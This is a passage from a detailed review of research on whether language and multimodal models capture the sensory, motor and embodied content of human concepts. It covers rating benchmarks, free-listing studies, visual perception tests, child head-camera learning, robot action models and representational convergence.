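People disagree about such ratings, so for each scale the researchers compared the model's agreement with individual people against the agreement between pairs of people. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| | Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Actions (5 scales) |
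|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The benchmark is fairly lenient. One person's ratings contain quirks and mistakes, so a model that gives a typical answer can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. GPT-4 did this for vision, touch and actions with the hand or arm. The sensory and motor comparisons also used far fewer pairs of people than the others, which makes a shortfall harder to detect. The gap was real, though, because most of the models still fell short on most of these scales.

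The general claim that models lose more of a concept the closer it is to the body fits the OpenAI models much better than the Google ones. Xu and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis, with a separate set of distances for each group of scales. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both senses and actions. One of them, PaLM, also failed to return ratings for many of the words.

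Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor ratings may be weak because people rarely write about how their bodies move, which leaves little text to learn from, or because motor knowledge depends more on having a body. These are again the finite-data and embodiment explanations. This experiment can't separate them, because a model that lacked a body also had to rely on what people chose to write.

The comparison between models seemed to show that images help. The researchers measured how closely people's ratings on each scale followed their ratings for vision. Imageability, for example, was closely related to vision, while taste was almost unrelated. This measure accounted for 70% of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

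But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and some scales had more room for improvement. On pleasantness, GPT-3.5's ratings already had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, and the correlation rose only to 0.93 with GPT-4. On concreteness, which is closely tied to vision, it rose from 0.71 to 0.93. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images therefore can't have been necessary for results at that level.

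The models in this study are now old. The GPT ratings date from May and June 2023, and the Gemini model was the first version. The results show what these models had learned from text and some images by then, which may be much less than models can learn from them.

### Rating a word and describing it

A more recent comparison, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026), covers 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and looks at abstract words such as "justice". According to Barsalou's theory, people understand even abstract words through experience, including emotions and bodily states.

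In their main test, they asked models to write down four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions followed those of an earlier experiment with German speakers and did not mention senses or emotions. The example in the prompt was "sympathy", with four answers from different categories, "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A hug is something people can sense, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only loosely associated with sympathy.

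For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the answers fell into each category, and correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns. The best correlation, averaged over the four categories, was about 0.37. They estimate that the shares from two separate groups of people would correlate at 0.97.

Compared with people, models gave more loose verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned things people can see, hear or touch about as often as people did, but in response to different words. We might have expected sensory answers to be rare if missing senses were the main problem.

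A second experiment used 236 abstract words and a different task, in which people or models gave clues to help a partner guess the word. The best model reached about 0.36, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. In both experiments, the models' answers were much closer to one another's than to people's, even though different companies had built the models. Larger models were no better. The best model in the first experiment was an older one, Llama 3.1 70B.

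Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and self-motion, and got far better results.

| | Listing freely | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, senses | Rating, self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
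| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The main text gives the human ceiling for the ratings as about 0.89, which would put the best model about 0.13 below it. An appendix gives the ceiling as 0.78, which would leave almost no gap. With either figure, the best models are much closer to people in the ratings than in free listing.

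The ratings for the senses suggest much has changed since 2023. They also depend on model size. The text-only Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. Images do not seem to be decisive, since the text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 and its counterpart also trained on images scored 0.30.

Many large models still do poorly on self-motion, but learning from text can't be the only reason. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, scored 0.69 on this dimension, while Google's much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. Some large models may interpret the question differently from people. The dimension also rests on a single question, so it provides weaker evidence about bodily action than the five Lancaster scales do.

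### How large the gap in free listing is

The difference between 0.37 and 0.97 probably overstates how unusual the models are, for two reasons.

The human ceiling compares one group of people with another. A group's average evens out differences in jobs, memories and moods, so it is much steadier than any one person's answers. The researchers ran each model ten times, which is more like asking the same person ten times. More repetition doesn't help much. When they ran one small model 100 times, its score rose only from 0.31 to 0.32. To know how far a model differs from an individual, we would also need the correlation between one person and a group.

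Second, the answers have to be sorted into categories such as emotions and social situations. The original researchers sorted people's answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sorted the models'. Gemini agreed with a human expert on 67% of answers, compared with 77% agreement between two human coders in the original study. Chlapanis and colleagues recoded three models' answers by hand and found almost no change in the scores, which rules out a problem peculiar to the automatic coder. But two teams of humans can also apply the same categories differently, and the ceiling of 0.97 doesn't account for this.

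Neither problem is likely to explain most of a gap this large, and neither can explain why models overuse verbal associations in particular or resemble one another so closely.

The claim that the gap is specific to abstract words is less convincing. In the second experiment, the models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but still scored only between 0.29 and 0.53, against a human ceiling of at least 0.92. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the task of listing properties, whether the word is concrete or abstract.

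### Looking inside the models

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for sensory and emotional information inside two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that convert a model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a feature, tends to respond to a recognisable theme.

To find candidate features, the researchers gave the models sentences like easy riddles, with the last word missing. One described friends who pretend to forget a birthday and then jump out of the dark, and the answer was "surprise". A feature became a candidate if it was active just before at least five words of the same kind, such as words for emotions. The researchers then checked whether each candidate's activity matched human ratings of other words.

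For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of thousands of features will always produce some correlation by chance, but with 751 words, chance would very rarely produce one above 0.2. The researchers could also influence a model's answers by fixing a feature at a high value. Doing this with a social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points. The corresponding increases were 9.4 points for an internal-state feature and 5.3 points for a sensory feature.

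These features may represent topics more than experiences. One of the sensory features responded mainly to edible foods, and one of the social features to family relations. A feature for food would match people's ratings of taste quite well even if nothing in the model distinguished sour from sweet, because foods are the things people taste. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the features as broader than the dimensions they match, and they treat the steering test only as a check that they had found the right features.

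### Training on human ratings

If a model rates sensory words badly, a small amount of fine-tuning, which continues its training on a narrower set of examples, may show whether it lacks the information. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers trained it on 25,938 examples, made up of the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words on all eleven dimensions, and tested it on 1,572 other words.

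After training, the match between the model's arrangement of the test words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. For "shouter", the original model gave a rather flat profile across the eleven dimensions, while the trained model's profile had clear peaks for hearing and for actions with the mouth, much like the human one.

The improvement carried over between languages. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached a match of 0.577 on the English words, and the version trained on English ratings raised the match on Dutch words from 0.125 to 0.641. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the match with English ratings of actions, from 0.105 to 0.345. Evidently, knowing how strongly people associate a word with touch or vision helps predict how strongly they associate it with movement.

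The researchers also fine-tuned another copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, but this worked much less well. This copy's ratings were no better than the original model's on five of the eleven dimensions, and its match for actions rose only from 0.105 to 0.140. Wu and colleagues conclude that what a model learns depends heavily on the form of the task. But this copy trained on only 800 questions, about a thirtieth as many examples as the English version, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

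The model learned to predict what people say about their experience, and its ratings came to resemble human ones. The study describes the result as a more "embodied" representation, although the model gained no new sensory or motor contact with the world.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

These results fit two accounts. Language models may lack much of the sensory and bodily content of human concepts, or they may have learned a good deal of it from text but use it only when something in the task calls for it.

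Wu and colleagues' result favours the second account for ratings. Their training examples included no ratings for the test words, so any information the model had about how people experience a shouter must have predated that training. Training on these examples may have taught the model to convert that information into a number from 0 to 5, or to give "shouter" roughly the ratings of similar words in the training set. Either way, the information that distinguishes "shouter" from "velvet" came from earlier training.

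The same result weakens the idea that motor knowledge is missing from text. GPT-4o-mini has been trained on images as well as text, but it has no experience of moving a body. After training on English ratings, its lowest correlation with human ratings was 0.56, for taste, and its correlations for all five kinds of action were higher. Wu and colleagues attribute the result for taste to the human ratings, most of which are close to zero because few words relate to taste.

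How the question is asked also seems to matter a great deal. Before any extra training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's for touch and slightly below zero for vision. GPT-4 had reached 0.76 for touch in the 2023 ratings. Xu and colleagues gave their models whole lists that began with a few words chosen as clear examples, while Wu and colleagues asked about one word at a time. The models and words also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to believe that a model trained on images couldn't identify which words refer to visible things.

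The evidence on free listing is less clear. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that models recognise the dimensions of human experience but don't draw on them as humans do. However, their listing tests used abstract nouns, while their rating test used nouns ranging from abstract to concrete. High correlations are easier to get when some words are obviously sensory and others obviously aren't. The argument would be stronger if models also rated the original 293 nouns well.

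Steering can make a model produce more emotional or social answers, so it has suitable words available. But Chlapanis and colleagues say that steering does not close the gap with people, because holding a feature at an artificially high value overrides the way the model normally works. A better experiment would train a model on people's lists for half of the nouns and then test it on the rest. If its lists for the remaining nouns became much more like people's, the model must already have had most of the knowledge.

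The lists may also reflect how companies train chatbots. Training them to give clear and generally useful answers may push them towards dictionary-like words. Asked about "freedom", a person might write "the last day of school", while a chatbot might write "independence". This would help explain why models from different companies resemble one another, and the lists would then be weak evidence of what the models know.

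### What ratings and lists measure

In the rating experiments, the models rated human experience rather than their own. When Xu and colleagues used the original Lancaster question, about how much "you" experience something, they kept getting replies that the models had no body, so they had to ask how much "human beings" experience it instead. A person born without a sense of smell could answer that question well, giving "rose" a high score for smell. Good answers therefore show that a model has learned that roses smell, but not that it has learned what they smell like.

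The ratings are also very coarse, because they record how strongly people experience something through each sense but not what the experience is like. Lemon juice and chocolate would both get high scores for taste, and their profiles might be nearly identical even though they taste very different. A model could match all eleven human ratings perfectly and still miss most of the sensory difference between the two. The fine-tuned model's improvement to 0.724 is on this coarse scale.

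Memorisation may also be a problem. The Lancaster norms have been public since 2019, so the ratings may have been in the models' training data. The poor results in 2023 suggest that those models had not memorised much. Memorisation is harder to rule out for newer models with better scores, and doing so would require testing them on ratings collected after their training.

Property lists avoid some of these weaknesses because they don't supply the dimensions in advance. But they show what comes to mind first, only a small part of what someone knows. Few people would list "has knees" for "footballer", although everyone knows it. The answers also depend on the instructions. The first experiment in *The Grounding Gap* invited any association, while the second told participants to avoid loose associations and help a partner guess the word.

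*Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, a LessWrong post, discusses a study by Suresh and colleagues (2023) of concepts in two categories, tools and reptiles or amphibians. The study found that people's concepts kept much the same structure across tasks, while the structure obtained from language models varied more with the task. If this is still true of newer models, any single score for how humanlike a model's concepts are will depend on the test used.

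A concept also lets someone recognize which things belong to a kind, and neither ratings nor lists test this ability. A model may know that people experience velvet mainly by touch and sight, and that it is soft and expensive, but still be unable to pick velvet out of a pile of fabrics. To test whether it can, a researcher has to give the model something other than words to sort.

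## What images, video and action add

Step 2 of the argument, that networks lack grounding in sensing and acting, fits language models less well than it once did. Many chatbots are now multimodal models, which learn from images, sound or other sensor data as well as text, and engineers use similar networks to control robots. If the lack of grounding explains why networks fall short of human concepts, images should help with concepts that depend on sight, and controlling a body should help with concepts that depend on action.

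### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, so engineers turn pictures into vectors too. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which has an encoder for the picture, a language model, and an interface that connects them. In a typical system, the encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and produces a vector for each. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 vectors. The interface converts these to the length the language model expects, and the model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question.

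Many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, as CLIP did with about 400 million pairs from the internet. The network receives a batch of pictures and captions and calculates a similarity score *sᵢⱼ* between each picture *i* and each caption *j*. Its loss for picture *i* is

loss = −ln [exp(*sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*)]

Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach scores 4 with its own caption, 2 with "a red car" and 1 with "a bowl of soup". The formula gives the right caption a probability of 84% and a loss of 0.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the first score relative to the other two.

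The network therefore learns whatever helps it tell one caption from another. Real batches are far larger than three, so it has to make much finer distinctions than dog from soup, but mostly ones that people write down. Learning which way the dog faces helps only if some captions mention it. The photograph itself doesn't show how hard the dog pulls on its lead or how much its bite hurts, and the network can't find out what would have happened if the photographer had stepped closer.

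Engineers can add other sensors in much the same way. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Omni*, connected eight kinds of sensor data to a language model, including touch, heat, radar and smell. They wrote the path from a sensor reading *x* to the vectors *Z* that enter the language model as

*Z* = *P*(*E*(*T*(*x*)))

where *T* cuts the reading into pieces, *E* is an encoder shared by all eight, and *P* is an interface specific to each sense. Touch and heat readings go through the same patch-cutting step as photographs. In the first stage of training, the new components learn to produce vectors that match a written caption of each reading, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. In the second stage, small additional components inside the language model learn to process each sense separately. Xiong and colleagues report that the result outperforms both general and specialised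 systems on most of 12 benchmarks.

A touch sensor can affect what a language model answers, which gives the model a causal link to the world that a text-only model lacks. But much of the training consists of learning what people would write about a reading. The model learns to answer "hot" when the sensor touches a hot stove, without learning to pull the sensor away.

### Whether images improve knowledge of the senses

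Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether training on images helps models answer questions about sensory experience. Their main test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question is which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and another is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions are all in text, so the same test works for text-only models.

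The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69.0% right, compared with 86.0% for people. Four of the multimodal models started from a text-only model that was also tested, so Yang and colleagues could compare each with its starting point.

| Starting model | All questions, text only | All questions, with images | Visual questions, text only | Visual questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3% | 41.6% | 32.6% | 35.3% |
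| Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.4% | 51.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3% | 63.9% | 52.8% | 54.5% |

Adding images raised the overall score by 2.3 percentage points on average. By comparison, the text-only Qwen2 with 72 billion weights scored 13 points higher than the version with 7 billion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly above people's 88.0%, but only 60.0% on questions about sight, where people scored 85.2%. The embodiment explanation does not easily explain this pattern, because the model had learned from images but had never touched or tasted anything. Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the highest score of any model on the visual questions, at 61.1%.

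However, the two groups of questions differ in more than the sense involved. The taste questions mostly compare familiar foods, and people often write about how food tastes. Many of the visual questions require imagining a change, such as folding a rectangle or rotating a numeral. Questions about symbols were the hardest for the models, followed by questions about the body. A defender of embodiment could reasonably point to the body questions, since a person can check an answer about their elbows by putting their hands behind their back.

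The human score is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only seven graduate students, with two answers to each question. They scored just 66% on questions about colour attributes, some of which may have debatable answers. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on part of the test, its score on the remaining questions rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, so some of the original gap came from unfamiliarity with this kind of question. It still scored only 67% on the three spatial categories, compared with 91% for people. Fine-tuning did not noticeably improve the Qwen2 models.

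A second test used 349 sets of three adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed a set if its vector for the first word was closer to the synonym's vector than to the opposite's, which would happen half the time by chance. BERT, an older text-only model, did best overall with 72.2%, and CLIP scored 71.1%. CLIP did best on visual adjectives, at 75.4%. This test is weaker evidence about sensory knowledge, because opposites such as "dry" and "wet" also occur in similar sentences.

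Most of the models in both tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The comparison within pairs is more informative, and it suggests that learning from captioned pictures adds little to what a model can express in words about the senses. This is consistent with the previous section's finding that a text-only model matched GPT-4's ratings of sensory words.

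### Features that a sentence implies

According to Barsalou's theory, people simulate what a sentence describes. Psychologists call this embodied simulation, and they test it using details that a sentence implies but doesn't state. For example, someone who reads that a carpenter hammered a nail into a wall may respond faster to a picture of a horizontal nail than to a vertical one.

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) adapted these methods for multimodal models in four preregistered studies. In the first, models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to implied size, orientation or volume. In the second, the researchers looked for the causes of this insensitivity. In the third, the models' sensitivity could not fully explain how people behaved on the same task.

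The fourth study compared how well two designs predicted people's responses to shape. CLIP processes pictures and text separately and compares them only at the end, while an earlier model called ViLT processes them together. ViLT predicted the responses better, although it had learned from far less data. The way a network combines pictures and text therefore seems to matter, as well as the amount of data it learns from.

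Captions may explain the first result. People often mention colours, and an object's name conveys a lot about its shape, but captions rarely mention which way a nail points. If so, the models missed features that were visible in their training pictures because matching pictures to captions rarely required those features.

### Basic visual perception

Current models also make mistakes about pictures they are shown. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions that people can answer just by looking. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, and removed those that a model could answer without the picture. They then tested eight multimodal models and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right.

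OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6%. The table shows its results and those of an earlier OpenAI model on some of the 21 kinds of question.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Reading text content | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Orientation and change of viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Following a line | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

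These percentages don't measure how often the models misread everyday pictures. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, which lowers the scores, and allowed three attempts, which raises them. People have no comparable score because the researchers kept only questions that all three people got right. Some of the improvement between the two OpenAI models could come from removing the mastered questions, depending on which models the researchers used to identify them. The improvement is still large, and neither model has a body.

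One question showed a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto". Four models, given three attempts each, answered "grito" every time, which is Spanish for "shout" and the word a reader would expect there. This looks like a shortcut that training favours, because the expected word is nearly always the one on the page. Another picture hid a panda in zigzag stripes, and the models answered cat, tiger or fox. When asked to count 106 matching rings, they gave totals from 16 to 171.

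Counting rings doesn't obviously depend on having a body, so the worst results are again not where the embodiment explanation would lead us to expect them. But people do act when they count. They move their eyes, keep their place and look again, and the people in this study could also zoom in. Su and colleagues suggest letting models return to the picture while they reason, which would give them some control over what they look at, as a body does.

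Earlier tests that included human scores also found that people did better than models. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports that people averaged 93.3% on questions about visual illusions and anomalies, while every model scored at least 24 points lower. A few models scored below the 29.1% expected from random guessing. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten basic visual tasks and found that the children did substantially better.

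### Learning words from a child's viewpoint

Children learn from much less text than language models do, and from pictures that nobody has captioned. Researchers can approximate a child's experience by recording video from a head-mounted camera. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes one such collection, SAYCam, which contains 415 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months.

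In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 60 hours of recordings from one of these children. The network learned to match video frames with what people were saying at the time, using the same kind of loss as CLIP. Given a word and four pictures, it could often pick the right picture, even when the pictures came from a separate collection of photographs. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) extended the method to all three children, using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data. The result replicated, though accuracy varied between children.

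In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of English-language video from 48 children, or about seven months of one child's waking life at the study's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year. A child has to learn to represent what is in view and learn which word goes with it. The researchers separated these two problems by using a fixed image encoder, so the network learned only the word matching.

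With an encoder trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the network chose the right picture in 81.6% of trials with 60 common objects, where guessing would score 25%. With encoders trained only on the children's video, it did much worse, although still better than chance. Both kinds of encoder could sort the clean test photographs almost perfectly, so the difference came from how well they processed cluttered scenes at home. The internet encoder also did better when the test pictures came from the head cameras.

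The children's video supplied 9.7 million frames, and the internet encoder had about 175 times as many images to learn from, so this comparison doesn't show that a child's view is a poor source of visual knowledge. Frank and colleagues also leave open the possibility that children inherit some of their visual abilities instead of learning them.

Most speech at home was of little use for learning names. An automatic check found that only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the matching frame, though comparison with human judgements suggested the true figure was around 16%. Training the network on only the utterances that passed this check raised its score from 81.6% to 88.8%. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty, since the named object is often out of view or hard to pick out among other things. Adding a bias towards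 tracking whole objects improved accuracy by 2.6 points over the network that Vong and colleagues had used.

These networks also learn only a narrow part of language. Frank and colleagues' network treats an utterance as an unordered set of words, and they tested it on names for objects, not verbs or other kinds of words. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, it scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never came up in the videos. Its vocabulary also grew differently from children's. One-year-olds recognise few of the common object names, even though they have been awake for more hours than the videos contain, but their vocabulary then grows much faster than the network's.

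Such networks are also trained unrealistically, because they usually go through the recordings many times in random order. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained one in a single pass through the recordings, from earliest to latest. It still learned to match words with objects, and its results came much closer to matching those of ordinary training than earlier methods of this kind had.

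The videos are an unusual test of embodiment because they record what a child chose to look at. The network benefits from those choices, but it can't choose where to look, pick up an unfamiliar object or point at one until somebody names it. Its success shows that a learner can connect nouns to objects without acting. It is harder to tell whether acting explains the children's faster progress, because their memory, attention and social understanding develop during the same months.

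### How much text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, argues that text is too small a sample of the world to produce human-level intelligence. In talks and interviews he has compared the text used to train a large language model, about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes per second:

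16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is more than 50 times as much as the text. He thinks most of what people know about how objects behave never gets written down, so a system should learn it by predicting what happens next in video.

The number of bytes in visual data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall produces as many bytes as an hour at the zoo. People born blind receive almost none of this data but, with the help of their other senses, acquire most of the same concepts as sighted people.

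The opposing view is that text already contains much of the useful structure, because people write about what matters to them. Milano and Nolfi (2026) collect evidence for this view in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*. In one study they cite, researchers could use a linear function to translate the vectors of text-only models into those of models trained on images. In others, text-only models kept track of a described scene as a story unfolded, or wrote workable plans of action. Milano and Nolfi also say that models can infer what an object allows someone to do, but the title of the study they cite for this, *Distributional semantics still can't account for affordances*, suggests the opposite.

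Frank and colleagues compared the two sources directly by training a simple word-prediction model on the same utterances that their network had matched with video. The text model's vectors agreed better with adults' judgements of which nouns are related, with a rank correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.31 for the network. But the network's vectors still helped predict the judgements after the researchers controlled for the text model, so the video had added information that the words alone did not contain.

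The evidence therefore gives both sides some support. Text seems to be a good source for contrasts people often talk about, such as bitter and sweet, but a poor one for things they rarely need to describe, such as where their elbows are. LeCun attributes this weakness to missing data, which cameras could supply without a body. So far, though, training on captioned still images has only slightly improved models' answers about things people rarely describe.

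### Learning to act

Milano and Nolfi tested whether a network that learns to act arrives at the same arrangement of meanings as one that learns from text. Their agent moves around a small simulated grid containing balls, boxes and keys, and receives instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The researchers trained the network to copy the actions in 10,000 demonstrations. It learned to follow 95% of instructions to move away from an object and 85% of those to approach or pick one up.

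They then compared the agent's vectors for all 108 instructions with vectors for the same sentences from language models that had never controlled anything. For each instruction, they found the 15 other instructions with the closest vectors in each system and counted how many appeared on both lists. The agent's lists overlapped with those of three language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) by 68% to 70%, compared with 13% for random vectors. Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

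The overlap is less impressive given the design of the instructions. Each combines one of six verb phrases with one of three objects and one of six colours, so it shares its verb phrase with 17 others. Two systems could both place those 17 closest but in unrelated orders. They would then share, on average, 88% (15/17) of their 15 nearest neighbours, but have the same nearest neighbour only 6% (1/17) of the time. The actual results follow this pattern fairly closely.

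| Neighbours compared | Two systems that share only the groups of 17 | Agent and Llama | Agent and random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 29% | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 59% | 47% | 8% |
| 15 | 88% | 70% | 13% |

Most of the agreement could therefore come from sorting the instructions into the same few broad groups. Words shared between instructions could produce such groups without any understanding of action. CLIP and BERT received the same sentences and matched the agent on only 31% and 35% of the 15 neighbours, so shared words don't guarantee a high score. But an untrained copy of the agent would be a better baseline than random vectors, because it might already give similar vectors to instructions with words in common.

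The agent learned by copying recorded actions rather than by trial and error, so the results of its own mistakes never shaped its weights. Milano and Nolfi point out that their world is highly simplified, and that similar arrangements don't show that two systems have the same grounding.

Networks that control real robots learn from actions as well as text and images. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that add actions to a model already trained on the other two. The simplest method treats an action as another kind of word. If a gripper can move up to 20 centimetres, engineers can divide that range into 200 one-millimetre steps and train the model to predict the number of the next step. Other systems start from random noise and refine it over several rounds into a smooth movement.

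Sensors can give these robots some of the information that photographs omit, such as the position and speed of each joint, the effort it is exerting, and how hard the gripper is pressing. A small network turns these readings into vectors, which are used alongside the vectors for the camera image and the instruction. Some systems also predict video. MinD, for example, uses a slower model to predict what the camera will show and a faster one to control the robot's movements.

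Even so, the survey lists generalization beyond the training conditions among the field's five main challenges, so giving models a body has not solved the problem that Chollet describes. Kadambi and colleagues report that Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model with extra training in spatial and physical reasoning, completed about twice as many robot tasks as the base Gemini 2.0 when neither was given specific examples. This shows that the extra training helps with controlling robots. To show that acting changes a model's concepts, researchers would need to test the model away from the robot. They could compare its answers to questions about weight, balance and posture with those of a copy trained on the same recordings without learning to control anything.

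### Hunger, pain and other internal states

Kadambi and colleagues argue that cameras and robot arms provide only half of embodiment. People also sense hunger, temperature and pain, and must keep their internal state within narrow limits to stay alive. The researchers call this internal embodiment and propose building something similar into multimodal models, using variables such as energy or heat stress that change over time and affect the system's goals.

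Kadambi and colleagues base part of their case on displays in which about a dozen dots mark a person's joints. People immediately recognise a human figure, but Gemini 2.0 described one as a constellation. Later models recognised an upright figure but failed when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues connect this to the models' lack of a body. But they also note that newborns, who have had very little practice at moving, recognise such figures. That suggests the ability is inherited more than learned through bodily experience. Gemini also improved between versions without having any internal states.

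An internal variable could still change what a system learns. Suppose an agent's energy *h* should stay near 1, and its reward for an action is the reduction in (1 − *h*)². Eating adds 0.3 to *h*. At an energy of 0.2, eating reduces (1 − *h*)² from 0.64 to 0.25, a reward of 0.39. At 0.8, eating reduces it from 0.04 to 0.01, a reward of 0.03. The same food brings 13 times as much reward when the agent is hungry, so the agent has a reason to represent things by how they would affect its energy as well as by how they look.

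Kadambi and colleagues suggest three kinds of test: whether a model can keep its energy or temperature stable while pursuing another goal, whether it can respond to another agent's distress, and whether it can monitor its own internal states. They found no multimodal language models with internal embodiment in this biological sense, although simpler agents already had internal variables of this kind. In one experiment they cite, such agents helped each other only when the internal state of one affected the other.

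Passing the first test would not show that a model's concepts had changed, because a thermostat keeps a temperature stable too, and a programmer could add the rule "eat when energy falls below 0.3" to almost any system. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same experiences. Both would receive the energy reading, but it would affect the rewards of only one. If internal states only add an input, the two copies should group foods, tools and resting places in the same way. If the states change concepts, the copy whose rewards depend on energy should group unfamiliar objects by whether they can be eaten or used for recharging, even after the researchers hide the energy reading and in tasks where energy has no effect.

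## How closely learned representations match each other and human perception

A text model, an image model and a robot receive very different inputs, but they could still learn to represent the world in much the same way. If they did, the lack of a body would matter less to step 4 of the argument, that a learned mapping only approximates the human concept, because a text-only model would be approaching the same representation as a system with cameras. Researchers have tested this by comparing text models with image models. But two models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they resemble people. Other researchers have therefore compared image models with people directly.

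### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. A photograph of a dog and a caption about it are like two shadows of the same dog. According to the hypothesis, as networks get better at modeling either images or text, they recover more of the same facts about the world that produced both.

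Part of the reasoning is that each new task rules out some ways of encoding the data. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can use a huge number of encodings, but far fewer will work if it also has to judge distances, read signs and recognise faces. Larger networks should also have more similar encodings, because they are more likely to be capable of the best one, while small networks reach different second-best solutions.

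If the hypothesis is true, the kind of input makes little difference in the long run. Some supporters of learning from language alone have used the hypothesis to defend their approach, but Huh and colleagues caution that networks with different senses may never converge completely, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. People born blind are similarly limited in what they know about the colours of animals.

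"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. The paper then compared how image networks arranged pictures from Wikipedia with how language models arranged the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the image networks' arrangement of the pictures.

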